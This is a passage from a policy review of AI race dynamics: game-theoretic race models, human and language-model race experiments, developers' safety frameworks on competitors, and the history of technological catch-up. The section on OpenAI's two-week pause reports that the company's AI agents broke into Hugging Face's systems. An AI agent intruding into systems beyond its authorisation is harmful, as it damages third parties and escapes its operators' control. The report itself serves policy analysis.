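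The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is, which Fudenberg and Koh summarise in a single disaster rate. If safety research advances at a fraction g of top speed, the disaster rate has two thresholds, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, these are 0.5 and 1. If the disaster rate is below 0.5, two level firms cannot sustain a safe pace. Between 0.5 and 1, they may race or keep a safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 1, always racing is no longer an equilibrium. Faster safety research lowers both thresholds, which makes a safe pace easier to sustain.

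In the equilibrium with restraint, the leader slows down, but the follower still races until it catches up. Both then advance together at the pace of safety research. A leader that is too far ahead of safety research may keep racing.

Whether the leader benefits from slowing down depends on what the follower does after catching up. In one example, a leader whose rival never slows down earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing down, compared with 0.3448 by racing at once. If the rival will also slow down once it is level, the leader does better by letting it catch up. A follower close behind could therefore make the leader more careful by credibly promising to slow down after catching up. Secrecy weakens such promises. If a firm's progress becomes visible only when it deploys a model, the firm can build up a lead before its rival reacts. At intermediate levels of danger, restraint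 becomes impossible if that delay is long enough.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the incentive to race, using an illustrative scenario rather than measurements. Gan assumes that three labs racing at full speed would take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe on the way. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan sets the reward for speed so that racing labs choose to spend half their computing power on capability research.

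| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| One rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

A racing lab gets the full benefit of better odds of winning but counts only a third of the danger its speed adds. It accepts another month's delay only if that lowers the cumulative catastrophe rate by at least 8.3 percentage points, while labs acting together would accept the same delay for a reduction of 0.25 percentage points. Gan finds that removing the contest for the prize first closes about 91 percent of the gap in risk between labs that race and labs that act together. If each lab is first made to count all the danger it creates, removing the contest closes only 39 percent of the gap.

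Gan also finds that faster research partly cancels the benefit of more safety work. If every lab had to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, labs would raise the share used for capability research from 50 to 75 percent, yet the chance of catastrophe would still fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. This offset is milder than the reversal Stafford and colleagues describe. Gan's result suggests that a rule like the EU's AI Act, which requires testing but does not limit speed, could reduce risk without ending the race. Gan makes a similar point about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by six AI and chip companies in September 2026, which provides for safety audits but no speed limit.

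### Assumptions behind the results

Models with two states leave out competition between companies in the leading country. Armstrong and colleagues mention that enmity could differ between teams, which would affect which rival constrains the leader. Suppose an American rival is 0.1 behind the leader with enmity 0.2, and a Chinese rival is 0.3 behind with enmity 0.5. The American rival limits the leader's safety to 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5, and the Chinese rival limits it to 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. The lower limit applies, so slowing the Chinese company would not make the leader any safer. If the Chinese company's enmity were 0.75, its limit would be 0.4, and it would constrain the leader instead.

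A foreign follower may therefore add little to a race that American companies are already running against each other. The three labs in Gan's model race without any foreign rival. But none of these models includes the possibility that the US government might relax its rules for every American company because it fears a foreign one.

Most of the models also assume a single prize. If customers can easily switch to a later AI system, coming first is worth less. In Gan's model, making the contest half as decisive lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms earn profits continuously instead of competing for a single prize, and they still race when the danger is low.

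The models disagree most about what happens when the danger is very large. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, greater danger favours restraint. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes races in which players deploy early however large the catastrophe would be. Its argument applies when a state regards coming second as intolerable. Armstrong and colleagues cap enmity at 1, the level at which a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, and Stafford and colleagues keep it below 1, so no one in their models prefers a disaster to losing. If leaders in Washington or Beijing think defeat is as bad as catastrophe, better evidence of danger may not slow them down.

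### What the models imply for different followers

A middle power far behind the leader has almost no direct effect on the race. If its best developer is 0.9 behind and its enmity is no higher than 0.9, the leader can take full precautions without fear of it. The middle power also has little to offer in a bargain over restraint, unless the leader worries about accidents in the middle power's laboratories.

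A jurisdiction outside the race can still help one of the racers, but the models differ on which one. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, helping a follower narrow its gap with the leader from 0.4 to 0.2 would halve the leader's safety level. Stafford and colleagues find that when a capable and hostile follower is already gambling, helping it catch up could reduce risk, and so could helping the leader move out of reach. They advise middle powers to be cautious about this choice and think it may be better to build trust between the rivals or give both sides reasons not to deploy. This is the safest of the three options, because lower enmity never increases risk in either model.

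A near follower such as China has more influence than a distant one, since it may determine how cautious the leader can be. Its most dangerous period may come partway through catching up, when its technology is good enough to take risks with but its knowledge is still poor. It is also the most likely kind of follower to get technology in return for restraint, and its promise to slow down after catching up could have some value to the leader. Both the exchange and the promise depend on the leader being able to detect large-scale cheating.

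A bloc's own frontier project would affect safety differently depending on where it ended up in the race. Suppose the leader is 0.4 ahead of its nearest rival, whose enmity is 0.5, so the leader's safety level is 0.8. A European project with the same enmity that ended up 0.6 behind the leader would cost a great deal and leave that level unchanged. At 0.2 behind, it would cut the leader's safety to 0.4. If its enmity at that distance were only 0.2, because Europe would mind an American victory much less, the leader's safety would stay at 0.8. Now suppose the project overtook the leader by 0.1 and the old leader's enmity was 0.5. The project would then choose a safety level of only 0.2 under pressure from its close rival, even if it had started with strict intentions.

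In Gan's scenario, a fourth equal lab raises the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 81 percent, even though the calculation assumes that an extra lab adds no danger of its own. But in the three-state version of the model by Stafford and colleagues, two leaders and one follower can be the safest arrangement when enmity and performance are at middling levels. A bloc might still want its own project, either for independence or to have something to trade for technology. Armstrong and colleagues favour mergers, which would mean putting the bloc's money and staff into an existing developer. That would avoid adding another racer, but the bloc would give up some of the independence it wanted.

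## Experiments and company policies: do followers make leaders less careful?

In most race models, the leader takes fewer precautions when a rival is close behind. Researchers have begun to test whether people behave this way in simplified AI race games. Developers have also described in their safety policies what they might do if a competitor took fewer precautions.

### An AI race between pairs of people

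*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which people were paired online and each ran a company developing a technology. In every round, both players simultaneously chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Choosing Unsafe also earned more points in that round, 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival chose Safe and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one, which gives nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

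A winner could still lose the prize and all earlier points. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything. A loser kept its points no matter how often it had chosen Unsafe.

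The rules imply the following average payoffs in a nine-round race if neither player ever changes its choice:

| Maximum risk | Safe against a Safe rival | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Unsafe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At 10 percent, a player gets a higher payoff by choosing Unsafe, whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 percent, a player with only these two options does best by matching the rival's choice.

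Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses before collecting data. They expected players to choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent. They also expected a player's taste for risk, measured with a separate choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe play. The data supported neither hypothesis, and Unsafe play was almost equally common at 60 and 90 percent. The design may partly explain this, because a player whose rival always plays Safe can win with a single Unsafe round in nine. That round carries a setback risk of only 10 percent in the 90 percent group and about 7 percent in the 60 percent group.

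The researchers added the 10 percent group later, and its players behaved differently from the others. The regressions suggest that players chose Unsafe more often when the risk was low, as one would expect, although one of the paper's captions gives the opposite result.

### What the exploratory results show

After the planned tests failed, the researchers looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. In the clearest pattern, players who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if their rival had just chosen Unsafe. That would raise a 50 percent chance to about 65 percent.

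The evidence on position is weaker, and the paper's title overstates it. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. This effect is statistically significant in the full regression, which accounts for each player's first move (p = 0.048), but not when the first move is left out (p = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe move, a larger lead is instead associated with slightly more Unsafe play in the estimates. Simpler regressions that average over all these situations find no significant effect of position, though their estimates also lean towards more Unsafe play by the player in front.

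In the preregistered type of regression, the rival's move (p = 0.057) and position (p = 0.064) both narrowly miss the usual 5 percent threshold. The researchers also warn against reading any of these associations as causal, because each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race.

Fernández Domingos and Han then simulated a population of players who copy successful strategies. At a maximum risk of 10 percent, always playing Unsafe did best. At 60 percent, the best strategy was to open with Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90 percent it was to open with Safe and then copy the rival. With the simulation's reference settings, Unsafe play collapsed between 60 and 90 percent, but it did not among the human players. The simulation fits their behavior better when success has very little influence on which strategies spread.

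The experiment is only suggestive evidence about AI developers. The researchers had not planned to test for its main findings, so these are more likely to be due to chance. Unlike in the race models, a reckless winner risked only their own points. The players were also individuals recruited online, 44 percent of them from South Africa, who had two minutes for each decision and no colleagues, regulators or customers to answer to.

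The design also cannot show whether a close follower makes a leader less careful, because every pair started level and raced under the same rules. Testing this would require randomly giving some players a large head start and others a small one, then comparing how the leaders behaved. The result about the rival's last move is more useful here. If it holds outside the laboratory, a leader would respond to how carefully its follower behaves as well as to how close the follower is.

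### The same race with language models

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested seven language models in the two-player race. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time on average. Over the same rounds, the rate was 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, and 73 to 83 percent for three Google Gemini models.

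Players with similar averages can still play differently. When the researchers sorted all the games into eleven common patterns, people's games fell into all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's fell into just three. The rival's last move was the best predictor of the next choice for people and Claude Sonnet 5, but for GPT-5-nano the best predictor was the gap between the players.

The wording of the instructions had a much larger effect. In them, the researchers described the company's executive as having one of six levels of willingness to take risks. Going from the lowest level to the highest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A developer that used AI agents to help plan its releases would therefore have more reason to worry about the agents' instructions than about their natural response to competition.

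Some of the seven models may not have understood the game. In a separate check, Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Qwen was not one of the seven, so this result does not show how well they followed the race.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using only the two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 16, 27 and 22 percent of decisions, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither set of results shows the steady rise in danger that some race models predict when more teams join. But the payoffs also changed with the number of players, so this is a poor test of the prediction.

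Position had no consistent effect either. With no description of the executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading. When the instructions described a risk-taking executive, it instead chose Unsafe less often when last (50 percent) than when leading (63 percent). The researchers suspect this reversal occurred because Unsafe moves put players in front, so the leaders included many who were reckless from the start. The human data have the same problem, with winners choosing Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers.

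### What developers say they will do about careless competitors

Company policies are closer to real development than a game is. Anthropic published the first safety framework for frontier models in 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. These frameworks typically name dangerous abilities and the safeguards that a model with those abilities needs. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks both include some promises that depend on what competitors do.

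OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers the case in which another developer builds or releases a model with "High or Critical" abilities, for example in cyberattacks, without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm this, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI published it.

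These conditions would restrain OpenAI least if the competitor had released an open-weight model with no effective safeguards. Almost any safeguard is stronger than none, and OpenAI could argue that its own model adds little risk when anyone can download a similar one. Chinese developers release many such models, so a near follower could plausibly trigger the clause. But a follower reaches a given level of ability after the leader. By the time the clause applied, OpenAI might already have spent months selling an equally capable model with safeguards, and be protecting a stronger one. The clause would then weaken protection only against dangers that had already spread, and the safeguards on OpenAI's newest model would stay in place.

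The framework also allows competitors to influence OpenAI's decisions without OpenAI having to announce it publicly. When the company's internal safety group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already create.

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework. It was still using the framework's thresholds in September, when its *Path to Astra* classified Astra as the company's first model with Critical cyber abilities and called for stronger safeguards.

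Anthropic changed its approach more fundamentally. Its original policy committed it to pause development if it could not have adequate safeguards ready in time. In February 2026, it rewrote the policy to separate what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), explains that if one careful company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". PC Gamer quoted Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

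The policy's remaining promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, which could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress. The first three rows below summarise the policy's commitments about competitors, and the last row follows from their wording.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a significant lead | It will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as the lead lasts |
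| Every competitor at this level has strong safety measures | It will match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | It will make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor is close and has weak safety measures | It makes no promise to delay |

The last row fits the race models. It takes effect earlier than OpenAI's clause because Anthropic's promise can lapse once a competitor is about to develop such an AI model, before that competitor has released anything. The company says it would still strongly consider pausing in cases the policy does not cover, but that leaves the decision to its own judgement.

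Neither document shows that a follower has made a developer less careful. Anthropic writes that the situation it fears, in which one company pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". Both companies write about competitors in general. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are close rivals, so such a policy would make sense even if no Chinese company were near the frontier.

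A hostile follower can give leaders a reason for stronger security. Anthropic recommends that the industry have security strong enough to stop the most capable attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime. American developers would therefore need better defences against theft if Chinese or other foreign organisations stayed outside such a regime than if everyone joined.

### Chinese progress as an argument for speed

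Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, describes how governments and companies use competition between the United States and China to argue against regulation. Abiri, a law professor, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice": the belief that a country becomes safer by removing safety rules, because it can then win the AI race. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model trained to reason through problems, which gave people who made this argument a prominent example. Abiri documents several uses of the argument in the months that followed:

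- **January 2025:** President Trump dismissed AI safeguards as threats to "American technological leadership".
- **February 2025:** Vice President Vance said in Paris that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry", and warned that authoritarian governments were using AI to strengthen their armed forces.
- **March 2025:** OpenAI warned the US government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Google wrote of a global competition that policy decisions would determine.
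- **May 2025:** The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters said that the United States would otherwise lose to China, but the ban did not become law.

Abiri responds that American leads do not last long enough to be worth the sacrifice, citing a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from nine to two percent in thirteen months. But someone who wants fewer rules can use the same figures to argue the opposite, since a short delay can erase a short lead. Who is right depends on whether being a few months ahead brings a lasting advantage or only some extra sales and influence, which would be a much weaker reason to risk catastrophe.

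In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, make a related complaint about military AI. They argue that AI companies and some safety organisations use a supposed race with China to justify accepting more risk than older safety standards allow. They point out that American engineers developed formal limits on nuclear risk during the arms race with the Soviet Union. Safety standards were therefore possible despite a dangerous rival. However, limits on civilian power stations did little to slow weapons production, whereas a limit on frontier AI might slow the technology the two countries are competing over.

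The argument doesn't closely follow the size of the gap. Abiri traces it to 2022, well before R1, and OpenAI's public position changed while Chinese developers remained close. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supported "pacing the frontier" through joint action by developers and governments, so that safety keeps up with what the models can do. The proposal includes international cooperation and would bind competitors too, so it doesn't show that OpenAI had stopped worrying about China. But it does show that a company with a close follower can still ask for a slower race.

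### Slowing down with followers close behind

OpenAI also slowed down on its own. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused some training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It did so after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and after early tests suggested that Astra might have Critical cyber abilities. OpenAI's existing framework already required it to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

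OpenAI's pause is good evidence against the claim that competition makes any pause impossible. It is weaker evidence against the race models, because a leader several months ahead of its foreign followers can spend two weeks on precautions and stay ahead. American competitors were closer, so the pause probably hurt OpenAI more against them than against any Chinese company. A better test would be a long pause that let a less careful competitor take the lead.

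Anthropic withdrew its unconditional promise to pause in the same year that OpenAI paused. Both companies faced the same Chinese competitors, so how close those competitors were cannot by itself explain why Anthropic loosened a commitment while OpenAI slowed its training. OpenAI had just had a serious accident, and Anthropic was planning for a future in which others might not cooperate.

To show that a follower makes leaders less careful, researchers would need a case in which a developer dropped or shortened a safeguard because of that follower's progress. Repeated cases would be stronger evidence, with safeguards weakening as the gap narrowed and recovering as it widened. Speeches and lobbying papers cannot provide this evidence, because a company that wants fewer rules has a reason to mention China whether or not Chinese progress affects its decisions. A safety policy is somewhat more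 informative because it describes how the company intends to act, but the company can rewrite it.

Even if Chinese progress never affects developers' own decisions, citing that progress can reduce safety by persuading legislators to block rules for every American developer, as the House tried to do in 2025. In that case, a follower's perceived ability would matter more than its actual ability.

Followers could also make leaders more careful. Under Anthropic's policy, if there were strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model had contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic would have to match or exceed their precautions, and delay if it could not. So if a Chinese developer had such a model, a Chinese rule requiring it to prove its safeguards to outsiders could help tighten Anthropic's obligations. But one careless competitor with such a model, in the United States or elsewhere,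 would prevent this.

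## The history of catch-up and diffusion

The gap between leader and follower matters in both the race models and the developers' safety policies. Economic historians have long studied what determines that gap, mostly for technologies that took decades to cross borders. Chinese developers now match American AI models within months, so the older evidence is more useful for explaining why followers catch up than for estimating how fast.

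### Why latecomers can grow faster

In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962), the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued that a late start has advantages. A latecomer can copy machines that others spent decades developing and begin with the newest version. Germany and Russia therefore industrialised in faster bursts than Britain had, and with larger factories. They lacked some things Britain had relied on, such as private fortunes to invest in industry, but found substitutes. Big banks paid for factories in Germany, and the state did in Russia, which was further behind.

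Many poor countries never enjoyed these advantages, and the economist Moses Abramovitz tried to explain why in *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind* (1986). He argued that a gap gives a country something to copy, but that the country also needs "social capability", meaning an educated workforce, and companies, banks and public bodies that can run large modern enterprises. He compared output per hour worked in 16 industrial countries. Despite having the United States to copy, the 15 followers fell from an average of 77 percent of the American level in 1870 to 46 percent in 1950, then recovered to 75 percent by 1979.

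Social capability is hard to measure, as Abramovitz admitted, and researchers are tempted to credit a country with it only after it has caught up. All 16 countries were rich by 1979, so the sample leaves out countries that tried to catch up and failed. The economist Bradford De Long made this criticism in 1988 of another study that used the same countries.

Abramovitz also pointed out that catch-up slows as a follower gets closer, because it has less left to copy. Chinese AI developers may now face this limit. They have fewer advanced chips than their American rivals, but they have found a substitute of the kind Gerschenkron described. According to ChinaTechNews.com (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence's analysts describe them as building leaner models that may give up some performance.

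### How long technologies take to cross borders

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) estimated when 15 technologies reached 166 countries over the past two centuries. On average, a country first used a technology 45 years after its invention, and newer technologies arrived sooner after invention than older ones. The average was 47 years in their 2008 draft, so the result depends only slightly on the details of the method.

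Few governments recorded the arrival of their first tractor or telephone, so economists infer the date from later statistics. Their estimates depend on the assumption that the use of a technology follows a similar curve everywhere. If a country's curve has the usual shape but starts 20 years late, its adoption lag is 20 years longer. If the curve starts on time but stays low, the country adopted the technology promptly but uses it little. Since use grows quickly at first and then more slowly, the bend in the curve helps economists distinguish a late start from light use.

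Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, used this method to separate the two effects for 25 technologies and 139 countries. New technologies now reach poor countries sooner, which has brought adoption lags closer to those in rich countries, but the gap in how intensively the technologies are used has widened. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the list to 31 technologies, including recent digital and energy ones. It found that the average adoption lag was 41 years and that developing economies used the technologies about 53 percent as intensively as advanced ones.

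The same countries tend to adopt new technologies early. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that country rankings are very similar from one technology to the next, which fits Abramovitz's idea that a country's characteristics matter more than the particular technology. For a typical technology, the differences between countries shrank by about 4 percent a year, enough to halve them in 17 years. Convergence was three times faster for technologies developed since 1925 than for older ones.

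These figures describe the use of a technology. For AI, the adoption lag has almost vanished, since someone in Nairobi can open a new American chatbot the day it launches, but how much people use AI still varies. The ability to train a frontier model spreads very differently, and most countries have never acquired it.

### Inventing first or using widely

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks governments worry too much about who invents a technology. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, changes the balance of power only as it spreads through many industries, which takes decades. In his view, the country that trains enough ordinary engineers to use the technology gains most, even if it lacks the best laboratories.

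One of Ding's cases is the rise of the United States between 1870 and 1914. Germany had the stronger universities and dominated the new chemical industry, and Britain had pioneered many machine tools. But American manufacturers used machine tools and interchangeable parts in one industry after another, from guns and sewing machines to bicycles and cars. American colleges trained large numbers of mechanical engineers, and engineering societies agreed on standard screws and parts that any workshop could use. Ding argues that this is why the United States overtook Britain while Germany did not.

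There are other explanations. The economic historian Gavin Wright showed in 1990 that American manufacturing exports of the period relied heavily on the country's abundant minerals. Germany could not have gained that advantage by improving its engineering schools. Another economic historian, Alexander Field, doubts that "general-purpose technology" is a useful category, since historians can fit so many inventions into it. Ding also has only three industrial revolutions to study, and in each the winner differed from its rivals in many ways.

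His argument would matter for safety if governments believed it. A president who expected the benefits of AI to come through decades of ordinary use would see little point in dropping a safeguard to stay three months ahead. In the race models, the prize for finishing first would be smaller. Governments that expect AI to speed up AI research will not be persuaded, because they think an early lead could grow by itself. Some dangers also do not depend much on wide use, since a single laboratory with a single model could cause a disaster before anyone else had adopted the technology.

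### Followers in the nuclear age

Nuclear weapons are the best-documented case of a dangerous technology in which other countries followed closely behind the leader. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt about German uranium research. Fear of a German bomb was the main reason many scientists joined the Manhattan Project. By 1942 the German army had decided that a bomb would come too late for the war, and it left its physicists with a small reactor programme. In late 1944 American intelligence officers found papers in Strasbourg showing how little Germany had achieved. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, then left Los Alamos. Almost everyone else stayed, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

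Germany had therefore helped to start the American project while barely competing. The project continued after the Americans discovered how weak the German effort was, because by then it had its own budget, staff and momentum, and the United States was still at war with Japan.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the Americans, using a design that spies had passed to it from Los Alamos. Weeks earlier, the CIA had named mid-1953 as the most probable date. In January 1950 President Truman ordered work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb to go ahead, against the recommendation of the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers. The United States might eventually have built the weapon anyway, because some of its physicists had wanted one since 1942. But the Soviet test settled the argument while the United States could still have decided to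 hold back.

Secrecy delayed rivals less than its supporters had hoped. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one, Grace found that Szilard's campaign to keep fission research out of the journals had limited or ambiguous success. The campaign may even have alerted the Soviet Union, where the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed in 1942 that Western papers on fission had stopped appearing and wrote to Stalin about it. In another, Ord argues that the main ideas of AI research would leak even under security as strict as that of Los Alamos. Rivals would stay close behind, so a developer that put off safety work until just before it reached powerful AI would have little time for it.

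In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues, cited by Hatz, concluded that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, was more successful. It offered countries civilian nuclear help in return for not building nuclear weapons, and it included inspections and a promise from the nuclear powers to work towards disarmament. Stafford and Trager note that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have. They accept that alliances also kept the number down, and that critics say civilian assistance helped some weapons programmes.

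The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty changed the behavior of distant followers much more than that of the leaders. The combined American and Soviet arsenal kept growing into the 1980s. Boudreaux and colleagues think the treaty became possible only because each superpower could already destroy the other and both gained from stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. They expect no similar agreement on AI until the major powers share some idea of what a stable balance would look like.

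AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that mostly help countries that are behind. Inspectors can measure uranium, and a country that wanted a nuclear weapon had to build one. By contrast, anyone can copy an open-weight model, and leading AI companies sell access to their best products to the public, including people who want to imitate them.

### How far Chinese and open-weight models trail

Economists sometimes measure how far a country lags in using a technology by finding the year when the leader used it as intensively as the follower does now. Uruguay used electricity in 1990 about as intensively as the United States had in 1949, so it was 41 years behind. Researchers measure the capability gap in AI the same way, by finding the most recent date when the leader's best model was no better than the follower's current best.

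Epoch AI makes this comparison with an index that combines many benchmarks. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. Epoch AI also compared open-weight models with closed ones on every day from January to 28 May 2026, and found an average gap of four months. Its method favored the open models. To account for uncertainty in test scores, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the results, and it counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. When it required the open model's own score to be higher, the gap grew to six months. A rough calculation gives a similar gap of about seven months, since the open models were 8 points behind and the frontier has been gaining 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI.

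The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, runs its own tests. It borrows a method from school examinations, treating each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model succeeds is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI (2026) reported in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the gap had appeared to be two months. CAISI had fixed its list of tests in advance and included some that no developer could have practised on. It estimated that if DeepSeek V4 Pro solved a task half the time, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 percent of the time.

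Z.ai, another Chinese developer, released GLM-5.2 in June. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, and roughly as good as an American model from December 2025. On cyberattacks it matched one from February 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier in cyber skills by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

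Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 set off a new argument in July about how far Chinese models trail American ones. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat every American model in a test of front-end coding and ranked above the model that had been Anthropic's flagship until June. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a couple of weeks, but The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reported that the model was far behind in difficult mathematics. The British and American institutes then jointly tested Kimi K3 and the strongest American models on 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, guessed in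 *On Kimi K3* that the model was about six months behind overall, and at least four.

| Follower | Date | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese models | 2023–2025 | 7 on average | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight models | January–May 2026 | 4 on average, or 6 on a stricter test | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | About 6, or 4 on cyberattacks | CAISI |
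| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyberattacks only | 2026 | 4 to 7 | AISI |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | At least 4, probably 6 | Mowshowitz |

Newspapers often report the gap as a percentage instead. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) gave Stanford HAI's figure of 2.7 percent. Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate was 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported about 3 percent in October. These percentages depend heavily on the choice of test, because any two good models will score about the same on a benchmark full of easy questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 percent on one set of school competition problems, against 100 percent for GPT-5.5, but 32 percent on CAISI's hacking challenges, against 71 percent for GPT-5.5.

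It is harder to say whether the gap is shrinking. It is shrinking on cyberattacks, by the British institute's measure. On Epoch AI's index, open-weight models averaged three months behind from 2023 to October 2025 and were slightly further behind in 2026. The gap between the Chinese and American frontiers on the same index has both narrowed and widened. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by SCSP, an American think tank on technology and security, puts it at roughly 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 that November. The paper also puts Kimi K3 5 points behind Anthropic's Fable 5. By late November 2026 the expected direction had changed again, and Ahmed (2026) wrote of a possible gap of up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

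A lag of the same number of months also now means a larger gap in capability. Before developers trained models to reason at length, the frontier on Epoch AI's index rose by 6 points a year, so a model six months behind trailed by 3 points. The frontier now rises by 14 points a year, so a model six months behind trails by 7 points.

### How followers close the gap

Published research is the oldest route by which AI methods spread. Google's researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper, and developers around the world have used it since. Leading developers now publish less, but competitors can still learn from their products. When OpenAI released a model in September 2024 that reasoned before answering, it hid most of the reasoning, but other developers learned that the approach worked. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1 and published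 its own method.

Followers also hire people who have studied or worked abroad, though fewer than one might expect. Zegart and Johnston of the Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's papers had never left China to study or work. This domestic expertise looks like what Abramovitz called social capability, and export rules cannot remove it.

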